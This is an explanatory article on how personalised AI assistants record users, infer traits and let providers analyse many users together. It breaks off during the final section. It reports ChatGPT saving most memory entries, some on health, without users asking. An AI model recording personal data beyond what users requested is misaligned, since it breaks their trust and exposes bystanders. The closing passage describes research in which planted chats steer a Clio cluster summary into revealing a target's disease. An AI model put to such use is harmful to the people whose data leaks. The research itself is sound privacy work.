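# What Personalised AI Models Collectively Know About Their Users, and the Influence It Gives

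## What are personalised AI models, and why consider them together?

A personalised AI model is an AI system that uses stored information about a person to fit its answers to them. Suppose that, over one month, a user named Nadia asks the same assistant how to word a request for fewer night shifts, whether her new blood-pressure tablets could explain her dizziness, and what to write to her sister after a quarrel about their mother's care. These are ordinary questions, but if the service keeps the conversations, it holds a combination of facts that perhaps nobody else in Nadia's life has, because her manager doesn't know about the tablets and her doctor doesn't know about the quarrel. The conversations also contain information about her sister, who took no part in them. People whom someone else describes to an AI model, as Nadia described her sister, are called *bystanders*.

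Suppose a million people use the service much as Nadia does. Anyone able to study all their conversations could learn things they couldn't learn from hers alone, such as which tablets people tend to mention alongside dizziness, or which employers have staff who want to leave. The company that runs the service could also change how the assistant answers all million of them on personal matters like these with a single update.

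The *base model* is the trained AI model that all users of a service share, before it is adapted to any one of them. In today's assistants it is a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. A *personalised model* is the base model plus whatever adapts it to one user: stored text, connected data such as a calendar, or individually trained weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets). The *provider* is the company that runs the model and normally stores its users' records. A *user record* is everything the service holds about one user, including conversations, inferences, connected data and *memory*, which is information the service keeps from one conversation to use in later ones. *Aggregate knowledge* is what someone could learn from all the user records together, if they could read them or run computations on them.

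### One shared model, many private records

Most personalised assistants today consist of one shared model plus a private record for each user. When Nadia opens a conversation, software places relevant parts of her record in the model's input, before her question. Other users get the same model, with parts of their own records in the input instead.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) express the idea in notation in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. An ordinary language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the words before it, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎). In a personalised model, the probability also depends on the user, p(wₜ | w₍<ₜ₎, Uᵢ), where Uᵢ stands for user *i*. The formula doesn't specify how the model gets information about the user. Software can add text to the prompt, a retrieval component can look up documents when they seem relevant,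 or further training on the user's own data or feedback can change the model's weights.

That last route is less common, probably in large part because of the computation it requires. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) describes an approach in which developers train a small set of extra weights for every user, and calls the training computationally intensive. It proposes using a second network to generate the extra weights from a user's profile in a single pass, with no separate training for each person. Persistent memory has already spread through the big commercial products, and *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the systems that adopted it. Per-user weights could become more common if generating them comes to require little enough computation.

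The model that answers Nadia usually receives her record and nobody else's. The million personalised models do not exchange information, and none of them contains everything the million users have disclosed. What they "collectively know" means what a person or program with access to all the records could find out.

### How many people this concerns

OpenAI, Google and Meta each report more than a billion users of their AI services. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users. By early December the total was more than 1.2 billion, with over 100 million people paying, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in August 2026 that more than a billion people use the Gemini app each month, according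 to NDTV Profit's *Gemini App Surpasses 1 Billion Monthly Users, Becomes Google’s Fastest-Growing Product*. Meta claimed over a billion monthly users for its assistant in autumn 2025, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 recalls in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. That article rightly warns against ranking the services by these figures, since OpenAI counts weekly users and its competitors count monthly users. The figures also can't be added together, because many people use more than one service. Some providers are much smaller. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November 2026, according to Mediasat.

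There are also fewer detailed records than users, because some people ask one question a week and leave memory off. Still, OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post on ChatGPT's memory, refers to applying memory to hundreds of millions of users over several years. The records are getting broader, too. OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that run continuously and act without a prompt, can watch a user's connected email and calendar for changes the user may have missed. In December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan.

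Small effects matter more when a model has many users. If a change to ChatGPT's answers shifted the opinion of one user in a hundred, that would be 12 million people, and each conversation could still look normal. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) argues that modest effects can become consequential when they persist, reinforce one another or extend across a large population. The paper presents this as a reason to investigate and does not claim to have found such an effect.

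### Knowing one person, knowing many, and changing what many hear

Knowledge of one person, knowledge drawn from many people, and the power to change the output of many people's models can each exist without the others, but people who worry about these systems often don't distinguish between them.

If Nadia ran an open model, one whose weights anyone may download, on her own laptop and kept the notes on its disk, the assistant could draw on everything about her shifts, her health and her family, and no company would hold any of it. If a provider instead counted how often users mention dizziness together with a particular drug, kept the totals and deleted the conversations, it would learn something about a population without keeping a file on Nadia, though how well such methods protect individuals depends on the details. A provider that kept no memory of its users could still retrain the base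 model, or rewrite the standing instructions it places before every conversation, and all its users would meet the new behaviour the next day. A thief with a copy of a million conversations could learn a great deal about individuals and about the whole group, but could not change what the assistant tells them.

The reason to consider personalised models together is that, with the large assistants, the same company usually has the means to do all of these things, whether or not it does them.

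Records can exist without anyone reading them. When Nadia's notes enter the model's input, a program processes them to answer her, and no employee has to see them. For a person to read them, someone must have access, a reason to look and, in a well-run company, permission. For the company to learn something from all the records together, someone must decide to run an analysis and pay for the computing. A model also may not infer everything it could from the records. Li and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer private attributes from ordinary text, but add that this does not mean every assistant builds a profile of such attributes. Aggregate knowledge is therefore something a company could draw on, and a claim that it has done so needs separate evidence.

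Claims about influence need similar care. *Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or does through communication, fair or unfair. An assistant that gets Nadia to ring her doctor by explaining the known side effects of her tablets has persuaded her. *Manipulation* is influence that works by deception, concealment or the exploitation of a weakness. An assistant that played on Nadia's guilt about her mother to keep her paying for a subscription would be manipulating her. *Dependence* is reliance on a model that a person finds hard to reduce, or that displaces their own judgement or other people's help. Frequent use is not enough. Nadia might consult the assistant about spreadsheets every day without being dependent on it, but she would be dependent if she no longer dared to write to her sister without its help.

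The line between good advice and exploitation is not always clear. Telling a user a true and relevant fact when she is most upset could be either, depending on what the system's designers intended and whether she would approve if she understood it. Li and colleagues sensibly point out that advice often aims to change beliefs or actions, so a change in the user is not in itself evidence of harm. They suggest that an evaluator has to name the bad outcome and then examine whether using the AI contributed to it.

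### Profiling before chatbots

The idea that digital traces reveal private traits is older than AI assistants. Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied more than 58,000 volunteers who had shared their Facebook "likes" and answered questionnaires. They reduced the table of people and likes to a smaller number of dimensions and fitted simple statistical models to those. Given one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time; for gay and heterosexual men the figure was 88%. This is easier than picking out members of a small minority from a whole population. The result is still striking because few of the gay men had liked anything openly related to their sexuality, so the model relied on many weak hints.

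Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, made this kind of profiling notorious. About 270,000 Facebook users used a personality-quiz app built by the academic Aleksandr Kogan, which also collected data on their friends, as Facebook's rules then allowed. Facebook later estimated that the firm might have obtained data on up to 87 million people. The firm worked for Ted Cruz's and then Donald Trump's campaign before the 2016 US election, and it advertised its psychological profiles as a way to sway voters. Their effect on voters is much disputed. The political scientist Eitan Hersh told a Senate committee in 2018 that he doubted they had any. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology, and found some scepticism within the company about the methods' accuracy.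 The case is good evidence that data on tens of millions of people can leave a platform without their knowledge, but it does little to show that psychological targeting swings elections.

Cambridge Analytica also lacked the control that an assistant's provider has over what users see. It held data on many people but had to buy advertisements on Facebook to reach them. Facebook did control the feed, but a feed mostly chooses among posts that other people have written. Li and colleagues point out that an assistant can write a reply to the user's latest objection and ask a question that brings out more information. They hypothesise that this ties observation and influence more closely together than social media does.

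### An early statement of the problem

Before ChatGPT had any memory, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) at the Oxford Internet Institute described personalised models as "branches of a single model" in *Personalisation within bounds*. They thought there might one day be as many versions of ChatGPT as it has users. A model could adapt to a user's values, to narrower preferences such as length or formality, or to facts it remembered about them.

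Kirk and colleagues began by criticising unpersonalised models. Developers steer language models towards approved behaviour by training them on ratings from a small group of people, typically fewer than a hundred. In one project that Kirk and colleagues cite, five contractors supplied half of the data. They argued that such models already suit the tastes of someone other than the user. When asked what a wedding looks like, one system put Western customs first.

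This is why the nine benefits in the revised 2024 version of Kirk and colleagues' list deserve a fair hearing. Some are conveniences. An assistant that has Nadia's tablets on record needs less explanation when she asks about a cold remedy, and its answer is more likely to be right for her. A tutor can start from what a pupil already understands, and a legal answer can fit the country the user lives in. Other benefits are for people whom standard products serve badly, such as speakers of dialects and people with disabilities that affect how they communicate. Kirk and colleagues also expect gains in productivity at work, in users' sense of control over the technology, and in companionship. ICO's *Personalised AI*, an early review by the UK regulator, adds financial assistants and digital "memory banks" for people with memory loss. Most of these benefits were forecast by analogy with things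 like personalised web search, and there were few measured results. Some evidence on companionship has since appeared. Li and colleagues mention studies in which people felt momentarily less lonely after using AI companions, during a week of use.

The 2024 version also lists eleven risks, many of which come from the same features as the benefits. Users may rely too much on a very useful model, or tell a sympathetic one more than they meant to. Fitting answers to a person's views can reinforce their mistakes, and if that happened to enough people, society could become polarised. Personalisation also reduces privacy because it depends on personal data, which is often sensitive. The ICO gives the example of a virtual tutor that needs to know a pupil's progress and, if it teaches religious or social subjects, may also process information about the pupil's beliefs. Kirk and colleagues judge that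 profiling is more likely when a model infers traits from conversation without being told them, and that selection bias is stronger when it learns from users' ratings of its answers. They do not rank the risks by probability or severity.

One proposal would allow personalisation within limits set at three levels. The law prohibits the worst content for everybody, the provider adds its own restrictions, and users may adjust whatever remains.

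The scheme describes well what can happen to a user, and what follows when it happens to many users separately. It covers the provider's position less well, and none of its eleven risks is about what a company could learn from all its users' records together. The main social danger it lists is that people drift apart, each confirmed in their own opinions. It treats a bias shared by all users mainly as a fault of standard models that personalisation would fix. But personalisation may not fix it as long as every user's record feeds the same base model. Nadia's assistant may adopt her tone and remember her tablets, and still lean the same way as everyone else's on a question where she has never stated a view.

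## How does a model learn about its user, and what does it record?

Suppose Nadia asks her assistant for a meal plan in January and mentions in passing that she is on night shifts until the end of March. In June she asks when she should exercise, and the assistant suggests late afternoon, before her shift starts. It used her January remark but overlooked that the night shifts were due to end in March.

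The remark survived as stored text. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) calls this non-parametric memory because it sits in files outside the model. A long record won't all fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once, so software has to select from it. Software can store the remark and find it again in several ways, some of which are more visible to Nadia than others.

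### Saved notes and old chats

The simplest is a saved memory. During the January conversation, the model calls a tool that adds a note, such as "User works night shifts until the end of March", to a list attached to Nadia's account. The model can then use the note in later conversations. OpenAI launched this feature in April 2024. According to OpenAI, it wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip. The notes also went out of date because nothing updated them when circumstances changed.

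The January chat also stays in Nadia's history, where an assistant can search for it. A common method turns each passage of old conversation into an embedding, a long list of numbers calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Software does the same with the new question, then adds the passages with the closest lists to the model's input. Nadia's question about exercise shares hardly any words with her remark about shifts, but both concern her daily routine, so the search may still connect them. Because the search selects passages by how closely they relate to the question, it can return one that is no longer true.

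ChatGPT searches a user's history only when context from it seems likely to help, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Ireri explains that Google's Gemini can search earlier conversations whether or not the user refers to one. Ireri also reports that OpenAI turned memory on automatically for free users outside the EU, and that Google made its personalisation an opt-out feature too. Many people therefore have a record they never decided to start.

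### The "dreaming" system

OpenAI's remedy for stale notes is a background process it calls "dreaming", which summarises many of a user's conversations. The first version, released in April 2025, supplemented the saved notes. The version released in June 2026 can work without them, although some users can still switch back to the old list. It produces a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. It also updates the profile as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. The process should likewise put Nadia's night shifts in the past tense in April.

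OpenAI's demonstrations suggest how detailed such a profile can be. When a user asked what to buy for automatic flash exposure under water, ChatGPT without memory gave general rules for matching equipment. With memory, it named the user's camera, underwater housing and both flash units, and recommended a particular part. When it planned a trip to Singapore, it took into account the user's interest in wildlife photography, need for strong air conditioning to sleep, and dislike of cramped seating when eating alone. People mention such details in passing and are unlikely to expect a company to keep a record of them.

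OpenAI tested its three generations of memory on three abilities. The recall test asks questions that the model can answer well only by using a fact about the user. The preference test checks, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas gets vegetarian ones. The freshness test uses questions whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. OpenAI reported these scores for paying users:

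| Ability tested (OpenAI's own scores) | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and early dreaming | 2026: new dreaming system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The Decoder relays seven of the nine figures. The 2025 preference score comes from Chaudhary's personal blog post *How OpenAI's Dreaming V3 Rewires ChatGPT's Memory from the Ground Up*. The 2024 freshness score comes from *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, an anonymous AI Tool Briefing article. That score deserves less trust than the other figures because the article wrongly states that there was no 2025 freshness figure.

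The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed and scored the tests, and Chaudhary notes that nobody had audited them independently. Even by OpenAI's figures, the 2026 system fails about one recall question in six and one freshness question in four. The tests mostly reward the model for using what it has on record. As OpenAI describes them, none measures how often ChatGPT records something it should have left out, or applies a memory where it isn't relevant.

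The new system also needs about a fifth of the computation OpenAI previously needed to serve dreaming to free users. This reduction probably affects how many people have a detailed profile more than the scores do, because it allowed OpenAI to extend the system beyond its subscribers.

### Connected accounts

An assistant can learn Nadia's shifts without her mentioning them if her employer emails the roster and she has connected her inbox. Depending on the plan and the country, ChatGPT can draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that Google's Personal Intelligence feature can use a person's Gmail, Photos and YouTube activity.

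Giving an assistant access to a user's email and photographs changes what the record contains. Nadia chooses what to say in a chat, even if she later forgets saying it, but her inbox holds years of material she never chose to give an assistant, much of it written by other people. Google already stores the mail and photographs of people who use those services, so the new step is letting its assistant use them.

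Disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't remove old conversations that used its content. Details can also leave ChatGPT, since it may use a remembered location or diet to word a web search.

### Individually trained weights

Providers that train extra weights for each user instead of storing text typically use low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

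Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. The model multiplies it by a list of k numbers, x, to get a list of d numbers. Ordinary further training may change every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation freezes W and learns an addition to it:

W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. Together the two matrices contain dr + rk = r(d + k) numbers. If W is 4096 by 4096 and r = 8, the developer trains 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers instead of the roughly 16.8 million in W, a reduction by a factor of 256.

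The saving comes from limiting the adapter to shifting the output in at most eight independent directions. A condenses the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B expands those eight into 4,096 adjustments to the output. Training usually starts with B set to zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. The developer then runs it on examples, which for Nadia could be messages she wrote or answers she liked, and after each batch a program changes A and B to reduce the error.

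Storage would be a minor obstacle. An adapter for two such matrices in each of 32 layers would contain about 4.2 million numbers and take up around 8 megabytes at two bytes each. Adapters for a million users would need about 8 terabytes. Training them all is harder, and the hypernetwork proposal described earlier is meant to solve that problem.

### What the user can inspect

Nadia can read, correct or delete a note that says she works nights. Her adapter file, however, contains millions of numbers, none of which stands for night shifts. The individual numbers have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible r-by-r matrix M, the pair BM and M⁻¹A gives the same ΔW as B and A. She could question the adapted model about her work, but if its answers didn't mention the shifts, that wouldn't prove that the adapter contained no trace of them. She also couldn't delete a single fact from it, so the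 reliable remedies are to delete the whole adapter or to train a new one without the January conversation.

Text is better in this respect, but current products show users only part of it. OpenAI says the memory summary is a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources it doesn't display individually. The list of sources that can appear under an answer may also be incomplete. The old list contained the notes themselves, so Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* is right that the record is now harder to audit.

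Removing a remark from ChatGPT can take several steps. If Nadia selects "Don't mention this again", ChatGPT brings the subject up less often but keeps the original chat. If she deletes the chat, a separate saved memory made from it may remain. To remove the remark, she has to delete the memory, the chat and any file or email that repeats it. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off leaves her chats in place, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if she turns it back on.

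The remark may also reach the base model. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user switches that off. Anything the base model learned this way would be stored in weights that all users share, and Nadia's memory settings would not affect it.

### What ChatGPT recorded about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers to find out what the memory system had actually stored. The researchers found the volunteers through Prolific, a paid-research site. The volunteers obtained their data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to a copy of the data that a company holds on them, and donated it to the study. All had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Nearly three quarters were men, and almost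 all lived in the United States or Europe.

The researchers searched the files for traces of the tool that writes saved memories and followed each entry back to the message that triggered it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. The conversations that produced these entries contained 22,971 user messages, so about one in eleven of those messages led to a change in memory.

Only 84 of the entries, or 4%, followed an explicit request. ChatGPT created the other 96% without one, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's description of the feature as relying on strong cues. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". This search can miss unusual wording, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in languages other than English, so the true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower. Most entries would still be unrequested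 unless the search missed a great many requests.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify the entries according to definitions from the GDPR. It labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health or religion. Among participants, 54% had at least one entry in a protected category, and 35% had at least one about health. OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to remember such information proactively, but users made too few explicit requests to account for all of these entries.

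The labels are rough. On a sample of 100 English entries, the two human annotators agreed 88% of the time about personal data, and GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time, so the estimate of 7% could be far from the true figure. The 28% also depends on a narrower definition of personal data than the legal one, which covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Read strictly, the legal definition would include nearly everything stored in memory for a named user.

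GPT-4o also labelled 52% of the entries as psychological, meaning they described somebody's mental state. One entry recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions, and another recorded that the user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. These labels are more reliable, since humans agreed with the model 93% of the time. But the category is broad. Desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological entries, while emotions appeared in 14%. ChatGPT seems to have recorded people's aims much more often than their moods, as one would expect of a system meant to keep durable facts.

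The study reports that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users had said, but this figure is an average word overlap, the share of words in a memory that also occur somewhere in the user's recorded context. It doesn't measure whether the memories are correct. The context includes earlier memories, so an old mistake can make a new one look grounded. When each memory is compared with only the message that triggered it, the overlap falls to 47%.

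In a separate check that comes closer to measuring accuracy, GPT-4o judged that 77% of entries restated or paraphrased something in the user's history, 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. For example, when someone asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana, which GPT-4o rated as weakly supported. Some ratings were too low because the information had come from an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't have. On a sample of 50 entries, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time.

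Dash and colleagues then built an imitation of ChatGPT's note-taker from openly available models, using about 87 examples from five users. When they ran it on the donors' messages generally, between 32% and 35% of the entries it produced contained personal data, a somewhat higher share. The models took less than half a second per message. Anyone who holds the transcripts can therefore produce such notes later, regardless of what the assistant saved at the time.

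The volunteers were willing to hand over their chat histories, so they may differ from people with more to hide. The study also describes the older tool for saved memories, and Dir.bg's *ChatGPT изгражда подробни психологически профили на потребителите си* points out that OpenAI changed the memory system after the period the study covers. The study's percentages shouldn't be applied to the 2026 profile, which draws on more material and may well contain more inference.

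### Traits that users never stated

A model can also use a record to infer things the person never mentioned. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked language models to infer eight attributes of Reddit users, including age, income, sex and location, from comments on 520 profiles. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In their best-known example, the model identifies Melbourne from a comment about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre the city is known for.

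Human readers had supplied the reference answers from the same comments, with the help of web searches, so the test covered only attributes for which a careful person could find a clue. A model could infer these about as well as people could, at a small fraction of the cost. The 85% figure does not mean that a model can recover 85% of what one might want to know about a stranger from their posts.

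A newer preprint from ETH Zurich used chatbot conversations and a stricter comparison. Bug's *AI može predvidjeti korisnikovu osobnost iz povijesti razgovora* reports that 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain shared their histories, totalling more than 62,000 conversations, and took a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers trained a model to predict the questionnaire results from the chats. Its predictions were right up to 61% of the time. They were most accurate for agreeableness and emotional stability, weak for conscientiousness, and better for people with longer histories.

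A score of 61% is hard to judge without knowing how well guessing would do. Guessing would be right half the time if a trait had two equally common levels, and a third of the time if it had three. Neither Bug nor Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate prezice personalitatea utilizatorilor din istoricul conversațiilor* gives that baseline. Even if there were three levels, the model would often be wrong about individual people. The researchers considered the risk to individuals fairly small and worried more about large-scale use.

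Models seem to be good at inferring concrete facts that leave clues in the text, such as where someone lives, and less good at inferring personality. An assistant can also act on an inference without recording it. If Nadia asks about antenatal classes, the model can adapt its next answer to a probable pregnancy even though it has no record that she is pregnant.

### Stale, misplaced and misattributed memories

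Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated, so that it would leave her out of a travel plan. According to Hindustan Times, the chatbot then connected the divorce with his crowded schedule and with a frustrating day at work, even though he complained. The information was correct and up to date, but the chatbot applied it to subjects where he didn't want it.

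Other errors arise when memories go out of date. A user says she is training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and never mentions it, and months later she still gets meal plans for a runner. Dreaming should help with trips and temporary shifts, which have an end date. It can't correct a memory when nothing in the user's conversations or connected accounts shows that the memory has become false. OpenAI describes its freshness test in terms of the passage of time, so we can learn little from a good score about unreported changes like the injury.

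A model can also attribute what it remembers to the wrong person. A parent who asks about ADHD symptoms in a child may later get productivity advice meant for someone with attention difficulties. When two people share an account, one partner's work on a CV can affect the answers the other receives. Google has described a hypothetical case in which its system infers from hundreds of photographs of a user at a golf course that he loves golf, when he was only there for his son.

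Users catch obvious mistakes, such as an unwanted remark about golf, but mistakes are harder to notice when the model doesn't mention the remembered detail behind them. If Nadia once said she was worried about money, a later answer about her career might favour better-paid jobs without mentioning that worry. Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says memory certainly affects the results but nobody really knows how much.

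### People in someone else's record

Nadia's sister is a bystander. After their quarrel, the assistant may hold a note that the sister refuses to help with their mother's care. The note records Nadia's version, which she gave on an angry evening. Her sister may not know the note exists, and she has no account she could use to correct or delete it.

Ordinary requests constantly produce entries about other people, because users ask for advice about partners, children, patients and colleagues. Connected accounts add more, since Nadia's inbox contains messages from people who were writing to her, not to her assistant, and a photo library contains other people's faces. When the golfer tells the assistant that he only goes for his son's sake, he corrects his own profile and adds a fact about the boy.

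The Self-Portrait study can't show how often memories describe people other than the donors. Its labels classify memories by the kind of information, not by whom it describes, so some of the 28% with personal data and the 52% with psychological content may be about other people, who had no part in the decision to donate.

To protect bystanders, a user could leave out names or use a temporary chat, which creates no memories unless the user saves it. But advice about a family quarrel depends on details, and the better Nadia describes her sister, the more useful the answer is likely to be. The record may then contain more about her sister than about many of the service's own users.

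## How can knowledge from separate users be combined?

Nadia's sister may use the same assistant, and may have told it that Nadia leaves their mother's care to her. Their mother's carer may use it too. The provider then holds three versions of the family's troubles, but the assistant uses each version only when answering the person who gave it. The versions stay separate until someone searches across them, trains a model on them, analyses them together or matches the people they mention.

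### Searching and matching records

A provider that stores its users' records centrally can search them like any other database. Text takes up little room. Ten kilobytes, or about 1,700 English words, would hold a fairly full set of notes on one person. The same amount for each of 1.2 billion people comes to about 12 terabytes:

10,000 bytes × 1,200,000,000 people = 12,000,000,000,000 bytes

This is an illustration, not an estimate of what any company keeps. Complete conversations would need far more space, but 12 terabytes of notes fits on one large hard drive, so storage is no obstacle to keeping notes on everybody in one place.

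The access that companies have documented is narrower than an unrestricted search of users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations, reports that a small number of authorised staff may read conversations flagged for breaking the company's rules. A provider that can read the text could, with little technical difficulty, search for everyone who wants to leave a particular employer, but this is not a documented practice.

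A program could also match what different users say about the same bystander. Suppose Nadia has mentioned her sister's first name and town, and that her sister is a dentist. If one person in 500 has that name, one in 5,000 lives in that town and one in 2,000 is a dentist, and if these facts are independent, only one person in 5 billion fits all three. Among 1.2 billion users, there would be fewer than one chance match on average. If an ailing mother and a sister on night shifts also match, coincidence becomes very unlikely. These numbers are invented, and real matching makes more mistakes because names cluster in particular places and people describe their relatives inaccurately.

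After such a match, the program could build a profile of the sister from what Nadia, a patient and a former partner had each told their assistants, even if the sister had never used an assistant herself. No provider is publicly known to link bystanders across accounts in this way.

### Training the shared model

When a provider trains the base model on users' conversations, each conversation adjusts the same weights. The model might learn that people who start a certain blood-pressure tablet often ask about dizziness, without keeping a separate record of any one person. Similarly, if thousands of people rate long answers as unhelpful, training on those ratings can make answers shorter for everyone.

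Training sometimes leaves passages intact instead of blending them with the rest. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some people's names and contact details. A model is more likely to memorise text that occurs often in its training data, so it probably wouldn't repeat a remark Nadia made only once. But some of the extracted passages appeared in only one document.

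Providers have different policies on training models on users' data, and these policies change. OpenAI may train on data from personal accounts unless the user switches that off. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not train its generative models on users' conversations by default. The following year, Anthropic began asking people on its consumer plans to choose whether to allow such training.

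### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, finds patterns in large numbers of conversations without anyone having to read them. Suppose it processes the conversation where Nadia asked about her tablets.

A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted help with. Each answer is called a "facet". The model has instructions to leave out private details, so a facet of Nadia's conversation might be "asks whether blood-pressure medication causes dizziness". Ordinary software supplies simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

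Next, software turns each summary into an embedding and groups the embeddings with a method called k-means. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups, or clusters, stop changing. Nadia's summary should end up near other questions about side effects. Another model then reads a sample of summaries from the cluster, with some from outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a short description. Finally, Clio arranges thousands of clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse, so topics such as side effects can be found without anyone choosing to look for them in advance.

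In research runs, Clio discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Anthropic tested the sorting on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics it already knew. Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

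The method is also cheap. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 in 2024. At that price, analysing one conversation from each of 1.2 billion people would cost about $590,000, although longer conversations or more expensive models would cost more.

Anthropic's Clio tool can describe a population or lead an investigator to particular people, depending on its settings and who has access. Anthropic tells users on a help page that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific individual's behaviour. That description fits the research runs, but when Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation broke the rules.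 Before the 2024 US elections, it also ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting, and staff reviewed the clusters for misuse.

In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups use this system to study their own questions. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the studies by teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the teams received only categories and counts. The Oxford group's early results link warmth in Claude's replies to more positive feelings in users, and refusals or disagreement to users pushing back. These are correlations, and cheerful people may also draw warmer replies. Still, they show that the analysis can cover how people react as well as what they discuss. Anthropic has also used conversation analysis to look for signs that users were surrendering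 their own judgement.

Errors are harder to find when researchers can't read the conversations. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Claude will name a problem in every conversation if asked to, even in ordinary ones. A company that acted on such results could be confidently wrong about its users.

### How OpenAI classified messages

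Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted messages into categories fixed in advance. They took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. An internal tool removed personal details, and language models then labelled the messages without any researcher reading them. The labels recorded each message's topic, whether it concerned paid work, and whether the user wanted information, wanted a task done or was just expressing something. The models also saw up to ten earlier messages, because a request like "10 more" is unclear by itself.

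A fixed label reveals less than a written description. The label "Health, fitness, beauty or self-care" doesn't mention Nadia's tablets. A fixed list of labels also can't reveal kinds of use that nobody thought to include, which Clio is good at finding.

Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, a fairly small share, as Chatterji and colleagues note. But users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so this share amounts to roughly 50 million messages a day.

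The study also compared how about 130,000 users wrote to ChatGPT with publicly available data on their jobs and education, which a vendor had gathered. The comparison ran in a "data clean room", a system that lets two parties run approved calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. Six coauthors had to approve each query that touched the employment data, and the partner then had to approve the code. Results could describe only groups of at least 100 users, so if the sample had contained 99 anaesthesiologists, the output would have hidden them or merged them with other medical workers. The vendor deleted its dataset afterwards.

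These are serious precautions, and OpenAI also excluded minors, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of model training. But the study shows that chat records can be linked to facts users may never have typed into a chat. Whether a company uses such a link to describe occupations or profile individuals depends on the rules it sets for the query.

### Can an outsider get a conversation back out?

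In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio they ran themselves. They mixed invented medical chats with a public collection of real chats and tried to discover the disease in each invented one. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and planted chats designed to join the same cluster as the target's chat and make the cluster's published summary reveal the disease.

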